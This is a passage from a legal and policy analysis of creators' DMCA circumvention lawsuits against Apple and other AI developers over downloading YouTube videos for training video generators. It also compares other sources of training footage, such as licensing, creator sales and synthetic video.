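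The court can also triple the damages, but only if a defendant violates the law again within three years after a final judgment against it. None of the creators' suits has reached a final judgment.

For a large class, the $200 minimum matters more than the $2,500 maximum, because even the minimum produces an enormous award when multiplied by millions of videos. The Ninth Circuit reviewed a similar award in *Wakefield v. ViSalus* (2022), where a jury verdict over unlawful automated phone calls came to $925 million at the statutory minimum of $500 per call. The court held that the total could violate the constitutional guarantee of due process if it was wildly out of proportion to the offence, and sent the case back for the trial judge to consider whether it was. Apple would almost certainly cite that decision.

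### Whether a judge will approve a class

Without a class, the most that the three plaintiffs could win on the per-video count is $1.27 million. To represent other creators, they must satisfy Rule 23 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, and they need evidence, not just allegations. A judge has to find that:

- there are too many creators for all of them to join the suit individually;
- they share at least one important question of fact or law;
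- the plaintiffs' claims are typical of the others' claims;
- the plaintiffs and their lawyers will represent the others adequately.

A class that seeks damages must also show that the shared questions outweigh the individual ones and that a class action is better than separate suits.

Some of this should be fairly easy to show. The creators estimate that the class has thousands of members, and the question of whether the rolling cipher is an access control has the same answer for all of them. Separate suits would often be impractical. Fisher's eight videos, for example, would bring between $1,600 and $20,000 in statutory damages, which would cover little of the cost of suing Apple.

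The size of the potential award should not prevent certification. In *Bateman v. American Multi-Cinema* (2010), the Ninth Circuit held that a judge could not refuse to certify a class because the statutory damages would be out of proportion to the harm. Apple is more likely to argue that questions specific to each creator outweigh the ones they share.

#### Who owns each video

The creators say they can identify class members by matching the addresses in the datasets with YouTube's public channel information. That would show who uploaded a video, but not always who owns the copyright. If Fisher had hired a freelancer to film his putting lesson without a written agreement about rights, the freelancer might own some of the footage. Other channels repost television clips or use footage that nobody owns.

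The proposed class also includes "creators and/or rights-holders", so two people might claim the award for the same video. A judge could require each claimant to prove ownership after the questions common to the whole class were settled. That would be practical for a few thousand disputed videos but much less so for a million.

#### Whether Apple fetched it, and how

Without Apple's download records, creators might need separate evidence that it fetched each video.

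The download method also matters. The creators allege that Apple obtained everyone's videos "in the same way" and used them in the same model. The shared model is of little help to them, because the claim is about the downloading. If Apple used one program with the same settings throughout, a court could decide once whether it circumvented YouTube's measures. This would be harder if Apple's engineers fetched some videos and contractors fetched others, or if YouTube changed its measures during the downloading. The creators have reserved the right to propose subclasses, which could deal with a few different methods.

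The three-year time limit could also divide the class. The creators leave it to the court to decide, after considering that limit, when the class period starts. If the limit depends on when each creator should have discovered the download, Apple could argue that the court must examine each member's claim separately.

#### A problem in the definition

The proposed class consists of creators whose videos Apple extracted "through circumvention of YouTube's TPMs" (technological protection measures). Deciding who belongs would require deciding whether Apple broke the law. If Apple won, the class would have no members, so other creators could sue over the same downloads. The Ninth Circuit does not allow class definitions that depend on whether the defendant is liable. The creators can probably fix this by defining the class as the owners of videos that Apple downloaded from YouTube outside its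 player. They have reserved the right to change the wording.

If the judge certifies a damages class, its members will receive notice and can opt out. Apple's potential liability would rise from about a million dollars to hundreds of millions or more, giving it a strong reason to settle or to ask the Ninth Circuit for permission to appeal immediately.

### The dispute over injunctions and deletion

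The creators also want court orders against Apple, and the two sides disagree about what section 1203 allows. In the first complaint, the creators asked for an injunction against infringing their copyrights, and Apple (2026) wanted the court to strike that request.

A motion to strike was a difficult way to challenge that request, because the Ninth Circuit held in *Whittlestone v. Handi-Craft* (2010) that judges may not strike a request for relief just because the law rules it out. Apple's lawyers tried to avoid that rule by arguing that the DMCA allows injunctions, but that the one the creators requested was irrelevant to their only claim.

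In the amended complaint, the creators asked the court to impound and destroy the video files that Apple had obtained through circumvention. Apple's lawyers objected in a footnote to their second motion that the DMCA does not address what happens to material after circumvention. They said they would raise the issue again if the case survived, which it did in October.

The creators answered that Apple was confusing what makes a company liable with what a court can do about it. Ted Entertainment pointed to the court's power to grant injunctions on reasonable terms, and to *Apple v. Psystar* (2011). Apple had sued Psystar, which sold computers running copies of Apple's Mac operating system, and the Ninth Circuit upheld an injunction that, according to the creators, required the destruction of infringing products. But Psystar had also infringed Apple's copyright, so the case doesn't show that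 circumvention alone is enough for such an order.

The wording of section 1203 partly supports Apple. The section allows injunctions "to prevent or restrain a violation", and deleting Fisher's lesson would not undo a download that had already happened. A separate provision lets a court order the destruction of a "device or product involved in the violation". Download software fits that description better than the videos it collected. The creators could argue that a downloaded file is a product of the violation, but the provision covers products "involved in" the violation.

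An order against future circumvention would be easier to justify, provided the creators showed that Apple was likely to do it again. Kurbanov's websites were still operating when the judge ordered them to stop bypassing technical measures, but Apple may have finished collecting its footage years ago.

Deleting the files would also leave the trained model in place. The creators wrote in their first complaint that a model cannot delete or give back what it has learned from a video. Their request for destruction, as Apple quotes it, covers only the video files. To have the model destroyed, they would have to persuade the court that it was a "product involved in the violation", even though Apple would have built it after the downloading ended.

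## How makers of video generators can get training data now

A company that starts building a video generator in late 2026 needs millions of captioned clips, just as Apple's researchers did in 2024. None of the rulings forbids training on YouTube videos, and no judge has yet found that a developer broke the law by downloading them. But judges have let creators pursue claims against Snap, ByteDance, Apple and Runway over how they allegedly got their footage, so the legal risk of downloading is now clearer. The table compares downloading from YouTube with four other sources.

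| Source | Example from 2025 or 2026 | Price per minute | Main legal risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloading from platforms | LAION's 13.5 million hours, mostly from YouTube | Free | Circumvention and infringement claims |
| Studios and archives | Documentaries from the streaming service CuriosityStream | $6.25 at one seller's list price for HD | The seller may not own every right |
| Creators | Unpublished footage from hundreds of creators | $1 to $4 | The creator may not own every right |
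| A platform the developer owns | Google's training of Veo 3 on YouTube videos | Free | Limits of the uploader's licence |
| Synthetic video | Computer-rendered footage in Nvidia's Cosmos data | Computing and design costs | Where the software's own training data came from |

### Downloading from a platform

*LAION-BVD* (Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest public account of downloading on this scale. It describes how the researchers built the video dataset that LAION released in August. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 1.3 billion links to videos on YouTube, Vimeo and Dailymotion. They tried to download 130 million of the videos and got about 80 million, totaling 13.5 million hours. YouTube supplied 97.1% of the videos.

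Hochlehnert and colleagues ran yt-dlp on 2,000 virtual servers and sent their requests through a residential proxy network, which passes traffic through ordinary households' internet connections. The creators accuse Apple of doing something very similar. Hochlehnert and colleagues write that they used the proxies for "robust access". A creator's lawyer would add that the proxies make it hard for YouTube to recognise a bulk downloader, because the requests seem to come from thousands of homes.

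A company that used this method for a commercial product would risk the same claim that Apple faces. Proving that the training was fair use would not by itself end such a suit, because the creators are suing over how the company obtained their videos. The company would still have to show that YouTube's measures are not access controls, that it did not bypass them, or that fair use also excuses the bypassing.

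A company that gets the files from someone else faces a different risk. LAION openly publishes only the videos' addresses, captions and other metadata, but Hochlehnert and colleagues say that research institutions can also download the video files after accepting its terms. A laboratory that did this would never contact YouTube, so it could hardly have bypassed YouTube's measures. It would still be copying the videos, which could infringe copyright.

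LAION forbids commercial use of the dataset, but a company that ignored this would mainly face risk from LAION's terms and from owners who had registered their videos, which most YouTubers have not done. Section 1201(a) therefore puts the risk on whoever downloads the footage, even if someone else profits from it. Hiring a contractor to download it would not safely avoid this risk.

Downloading some videos from YouTube should not violate section 1201(a). The judge in *Google v. SerpApi* held that the section does not apply when the material a technological measure protects is not copyrighted. On that reasoning, a developer could collect public-domain films, such as many of NASA's, whichever measures YouTube applied to them. The developer would still break YouTube's terms, and would have to check that nobody had added music or commentary.

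### Licensing from studios and archives

Studios and archives can supply clean files, so the developer has no technical measure to bypass. Calliope, which licenses film and television for AI training, lists high-definition footage at $6.25 a minute and charges more for 4K or 3D, according to *Training AI With TV & Film Content*. Davis, the company's representative, said developers will pay for material that is hard to get any other way, such as a catalogue of documentaries from around the world, most of which is not on YouTube. Developers who license files also avoid pop-up ads in the picture.

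CuriosityStream has that kind of catalogue. The streaming service nearly lost its Nasdaq listing, and its revenue fell by 27% in 2023. Licensing its documentaries to AI companies has since revived the business, according to The Information's *A Video Subscription Site Gets a New Life*.

Google has been seeking larger deals. It has offered several of the biggest Hollywood studios substantial payments to let it train its models on their films and series, according to gen-ai.news' *Google needs Hollywood more than the studios need AI* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge. The talks suggest that YouTube alone does not give Google all the footage it wants. Studios have reason to hesitate because they would be helping to train a tool that might compete with them.

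The main legal risk with a licence is that the seller may not own all the rights it is selling. A film can contain music that the studio licensed only for that film, and performers' contracts may limit what the studio can do with their likenesses. A careful developer would ask the studio to guarantee that it holds the rights and to cover the cost if it doesn't.

### Buying footage from creators

Creators can also sell footage they never published. Bloomberg Law's *YouTubers Are Selling Their Unused Video Footage to AI Companies* (January 2025) reported that OpenAI, Google, the AI video company Moonvalley and several others were together paying hundreds of creators for it. The going rate was $1 to $4 a minute, and creators often made thousands of dollars from a deal. The companies valued the footage because it was not available online.

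*YouTubers are selling their unused video footage to AI companies* (The Star, 2025), a republished Bloomberg story, reports that most unused footage from videos for YouTube, Instagram and TikTok sold for $1 to $2 a minute. Drone shots, 3D animation and 4K footage sold for more. Ten minutes of outtakes from Matt Fisher's putting lesson might therefore sell for $10 to $40.

Sinima, a platform co-founded by a former vice-president of the video site Vimeo, came out of testing in October 2026. It gives each uploaded video a digital fingerprint and an ownership certificate, and creators choose whether to license it for training. gen-ai.news' *Worried About AI Training on Your Videos?* (2026) reports that Sinima values eligible footage at $4,000 to $7,500 an hour, of which creators would keep 85%. Those values equal about $67 to $125 a minute, more than 16 times the highest rate Bloomberg reported.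 Sinima is trying to attract creators, so these figures are better read as asking prices until developers are known to have paid them.

The clips in Panda-70M total about 10 million minutes. That much footage would cost $10 million to $40 million at the rates Bloomberg reported, or about $63 million at Calliope's list price. Even $63 million is about a tenth of the minimum statutory damages for all the videos on the list, counting one act per video.

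Licensing is harder than the comparison suggests, because those 10 million minutes come from more than 3 million videos and a developer would have to find and pay their owners. Buying video on the scale alleged in some of the suits would also cost much more. The creators accuse Nvidia of collecting up to 80 years of video in a day, which would cost about $42 million at $1 a minute. Buying as much footage as there is in LAION's whole collection would cost at least $810 million.

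A developer that buys a video from its creator avoids the circumvention problem, because the creator can send the file directly. The developer should still check who owns the footage, because a freelancer who filmed part of the video may own some of it.

### Making synthetic video

Developers can also train on synthetic video, but Nvidia used it only as a supplement to filmed footage when it trained Cosmos, a family of models that generate video for developing robots and self-driving cars. Nvidia reported in January 2025 that it had gathered about 20 million hours of raw video for Cosmos, and that computer-rendered footage made up about 4% of the training data.

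Rendered footage is useful because its makers know exactly what is in each scene. Software could simulate thousands of putts with different slopes and camera angles and record where the ball went each time. But people have to design the course, the golfer and the light, and a model trained only on such scenes may learn to make golf courses look like they belong in a video game.

Developers can also train on the output of an existing video generator. This is quicker, but the new model can learn the old one's mistakes, such as a ball that rolls uphill. It also shifts the legal problem to the first generator's developer, who needed footage too. The second developer would not have bypassed YouTube's measures itself, though the first company's terms might forbid using its output to train a competitor.

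Captions are easier to generate with AI than footage. AI models wrote all the short descriptions in LAION's dataset, and when Hochlehnert and colleagues had people check 134 video captions, the checkers found serious errors in only 2.2%. AI captions save developers a great deal of work, but they still need just as much video.

### How Google uses YouTube videos

Google can train on the largest of these collections, YouTube, without downloading anything from a competitor. In June 2025 it confirmed that it trains AI models on YouTube videos, and that these models include Veo 3, which generates video with sound. According to CNBC's *Creators say they didn’t know Google uses YouTube to train AI* (2025), YouTube holds about 20 billion videos, and Google says it uses only a subset of them and honours its agreements with creators and media companies.

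Google has not said how large the subset is, but even 1% of YouTube's videos could come to roughly 34 million hours, or two and a half times LAION's collection. This estimate assumes that YouTube's videos are about as long as the ones LAION downloaded, which average 10.1 minutes. The true figure could be lower, since LAION found its videos through links on web pages, and linked videos may be longer than most.

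Uploaders give Google permission when they accept YouTube's terms of service. Fisher keeps the copyright in his lesson, but he grants YouTube a worldwide, royalty-free licence to reproduce it and make new works from it. The licence covers use in connection with the YouTube service and the business of YouTube and its affiliates, including Google. YouTube presents training on uploads as normal. "We’ve always used YouTube content to make our products better," a spokesperson said, according to Net Influencer's *YouTube Confirms Google’s Use Of Platform Videos For AI Training*.

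TheWrap's *YouTube Videos Are Being Used to Train Google’s AI ‘Responsibly’* reported that creators cannot opt out of Google's own training. Some object that they never knowingly agreed to it. Melissa Hunter of Family Video Network said she had accepted YouTube's terms before anything like Veo was available, according to Dataconomy (2025).

Hunter's objection is strong on fairness but weaker on contract law, because companies often write licences broadly enough to cover products they have not invented yet. A creator could still argue that "business" in the terms means running YouTube, not building a product that might replace the creator's videos. Google would answer that the terms expressly mention its affiliates.

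Section 1201(a) is little help to these creators, because Google does not have to bypass its own measures. Google is more obviously vulnerable to claims over footage that uploaders had no right to license. If someone posts a television clip without permission, their agreement with YouTube cannot bind the television company, which could sue Google for infringement if the clip ended up in training data.

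Other developers own video platforms too. ByteDance's group created TikTok, Meta has Facebook and Instagram, Snap has Snapchat, and Amazon has the livestreaming site Twitch. But the creators accuse all four of taking videos from YouTube. If they are right, owning a platform has not always kept developers from using YouTube videos, perhaps because researchers had already sorted and captioned millions of them.

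### YouTube's setting for outside companies

Developers can lawfully get videos through YouTube if the creators agree. YouTube's *Your content & third-party training* explains that creators can allow all companies, or only those they select, to train on the videos in their channel. This permission is off by default. If a creator grants it, YouTube may then share the eligible videos with those companies.

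Everyone with rights in a video has to agree. If Fisher's lesson had a song in the background and the record company had claimed its share through YouTube's system, Fisher's permission would not be enough.

In December 2024, YouTube introduced a setting that lets creators choose which companies can train AI on their videos. At launch, the list included Runway and six of the seven companies that Ted Entertainment has sued (Apple, Amazon, ByteDance, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, but not Snap), according to The Decoder's *YouTube's new controls let creators decide if AI can train*. Other companies can apply to join. Apple's researchers released *STIV* the same month, so the setting came too late for that model.

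Creators have little reason to turn on the setting, because YouTube does not arrange any payment. YouTube also warns that it cannot control what an outside company does with the videos. Fisher could withdraw his permission at any time, but nothing in YouTube's explanation would require a company that had already trained a model on his lesson to make the model unlearn it. He would do better to sell the footage directly, if he could find a buyer.

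Google runs a public interface that shows, without a login, whether a video is available for outside training. A developer could check every address in Panda-70M and keep only the videos whose owners had agreed. The status can take up to seven days to update. A developer that skipped this check would find it hard to argue that it had no practical way of knowing what a creator wanted.

The setting could also complicate the creators' lawsuits. If a creator had allowed Apple to train on a video and Apple then downloaded it with yt-dlp, Apple would argue that it had the copyright owner's authority. The creator could answer, citing *Disney v. VidAngel*, that the permission only allowed YouTube to supply the file. Such cases may be rare, but they would add another difference between class members.

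### Do the rulings strengthen large platforms?

The rulings make it riskier for Google's rivals to take footage from YouTube, while Google can keep training on it under the uploaders' licence. They may also give YouTube more control over who gets training data, because an outside developer that wants many videos at once would find it easiest to get them through the third-party setting, and YouTube decides which companies that setting includes.

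Platforms have also sued under the same law. In April, a court refused to dismiss Sony's circumvention claim against Udio. In *Sustained YouTube scraping claim in US a boost for creators; questions remain*, Whitford (2026) called the ruling encouraging for creators and for platforms, which were "increasingly invoking the statute" against unlicensed training. Reddit, for example, is suing SerpApi, and Judge Engelmayer allowed the case to continue on 31 July. Reddit does not own its users' posts, but it can license them to Google and sue companies that take them without a deal.

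Google complained that scraping was a "deadweight loss" to its business, but the first version of its suit against SerpApi failed in July. The judge's reasoning suggests that a platform can't bring a section 1201(a) claim over such a loss unless it is protecting someone's copyrighted work with that person's authority.

Creators also keep some of their bargaining power. The claims against Apple belong to the people who own the videos, not to YouTube, and a creator who wants to license a video can send the developer the original file. Even Google, which owns YouTube, has been paying creators for unpublished footage and negotiating with Hollywood.

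On this evidence, the rulings help Google more as a developer of video models than as a plaintiff, because it gains an advantage whenever a competitor stops downloading from YouTube, without winning a case of its own. The size of that advantage depends on whether competitors can buy enough footage elsewhere at the prices above. A company of Apple's size probably can, but a start-up or a university would have more trouble.

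### The open-web objection

Critics think the creators' legal theory would harm much more than AI companies. Mike Masnick, the founder of the technology site Techdirt, argues that websites are using the DMCA to charge for access to parts of the open web, and that claims aimed at AI developers lock everyone else out too. In *Judge Rejects Google’s Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped* (2026), he writes that scraping an open website should never count as circumvention, whatever measures the site uses to stop it.

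Masnick bases his argument partly on the history of section 1201. Congress wrote it to protect locks such as DVD encryption, and companies then tried to use it against makers of compatible printer cartridges and garage door openers. He sees the scraping cases as another attempt to stretch the law. He also thinks Google is hypocritical to sue a company for scraping its search results, because Google built its search engine by scraping other people's sites.

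Masnick welcomed the dismissal of Google's suit, but the judge did not adopt his broader view, because she thought Google had adequately alleged circumvention. He also stressed that Google had no copyright of its own to enforce, which is not true of the creators.

The objection is most persuasive when applied to ordinary people. If the rolling cipher is an access control, anyone who saves a single video with yt-dlp bypasses it just as a company that saves a million does. In *Cordova v. Huneault*, a case unrelated to AI training, one YouTuber accused another of using such software to get clips for reaction videos. That use may be fair, but the judge let the circumvention claim go ahead. The Kleins themselves relied on fair use to defend a reaction video in 2017.

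A person making a reaction video could record the screen while YouTube's player runs, which leaves the player's checks in place. That may be reasonable for a short clip, but it is less useful to an archivist who wants to preserve a channel in its original quality before the owner deletes it.

The creators reply with an argument their lawyers made to Judge Seeborg, that owners will stop putting work on streaming platforms if anyone can collect it there without paying. The market for unused footage gives this argument some support. Developers pay creators for videos that are not online, so a creator who publishes a video may give up part of what it could earn.

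But there is little sign that creators are withholding their videos. They kept uploading to YouTube through years of large-scale scraping, and they still upload even though Google trains on their videos without paying for it. Some creators told CNBC they had not known about Google's training, so more may reconsider as the practice becomes better known. For most YouTubers, though, the audience and advertising income from publishing are probably worth far more than $1 to $4 a minute.

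### The burden on academic research

Researchers depend on YouTube even more than companies do, because few universities can afford to license footage at these prices. Hochlehnert and colleagues list 19 earlier datasets of captioned video, 16 of which took some or all of their footage from YouTube, directly or through an older dataset such as HD-VILA-100M. The largest of the other three, OpenHumanVid, has 70,600 hours of footage from films, series and documentaries, compared with 760,300 hours in InternVid, the largest YouTube collection on the list.

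LAION argues that large video datasets, and the models trained on them, are increasingly concentrated in a few technology companies, most of them American. This makes it hard for outsiders to reproduce those companies' results or check their models for bias. If universities stopped collecting YouTube videos while Google continued to use them, the concentration would increase.

American researchers have little protection from liability under section 1201(a). The current exemption for text and data mining does not cover YouTube streams, even when a university does the mining. A nonprofit university can escape damages if it proves that it had no reason to think it was breaking the law. That will be harder to prove now that several judges have accepted the creators' reading of the section in the early stages of their cases.

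European law is more generous about copying for research. In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg held that LAION could rely on Germany's research exception when it was sued over a dataset of images. Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V. (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)* notes that the case is now before the Federal Court of Justice. European law still requires researchers to have lawful access to works before copying them. The Hamburg ruling concerned images on the open web, so it doesn't settle whether researchers may get around YouTube's measures.

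So far the creators have sued companies, not universities. But their suit against Snap concerns a research dataset, Panda-70M, which Snap released for non-commercial use only. Apple's researchers used the dataset, and the creators allege that Apple plans to sell the resulting technology. The creators can cite this as a reason not to exempt all research. If companies could build products from footage downloaded for research, they could easily exploit a rule that excused every research download.

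A narrower exemption might work better. It could let universities collect videos for research if they keep the files secure and don't pass them to commercial developers. The Librarian of Congress could consider this for the exemptions that begin in October 2027, although researchers would have to show that the ban hindered lawful work.

### Changes since August 2026

Researchers have continued to release datasets built from YouTube. LAION released one in August, and *Kairos* (2026) introduced a much smaller one in September for training models to understand long videos. The *Kairos* dataset has 19,004 videos totaling 5,420 hours, about half of them from YouTube and the rest from the Chinese platform Bilibili. Its makers began collecting well before they published, so its release is little evidence of whether the rulings will discourage future projects.

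Licensing has also been active. Reports of Google's talks with Hollywood appeared on 1 September, and Sinima launched in October. World IP Review's *Hollywood studios group signs AI deal with ByteDance* reports that ByteDance has signed an AI agreement with a group representing Hollywood studios. The agreement could cover training data or what ByteDance's models may generate. The Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025), a list that the rights holders' group last updated on 15 October, describes the licensing market as "robust and expanding".

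None of these reports cites the rulings as a cause. gen-ai.news links Sinima's launch to filmmakers' growing worry about scraping. Google's talks became public less than two weeks after the Snap decision, which left little time to begin negotiating with several studios. Developers were paying creators for unpublished footage by January 2025, ten months before Ted Entertainment filed its first circumvention suit. The rulings may increase demand for licences, but the market was already growing without them.

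Developers' disclosures have changed less. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires them to publish a high-level summary of their training data, including whether they bought or licensed any of it. The summary need not list individual videos or explain how the developer downloaded them. Suno was much more specific in October, when it admitted using yt-dlp to take training audio from YouTube, but it was answering the record companies' second lawsuit and had to respond to each allegation.
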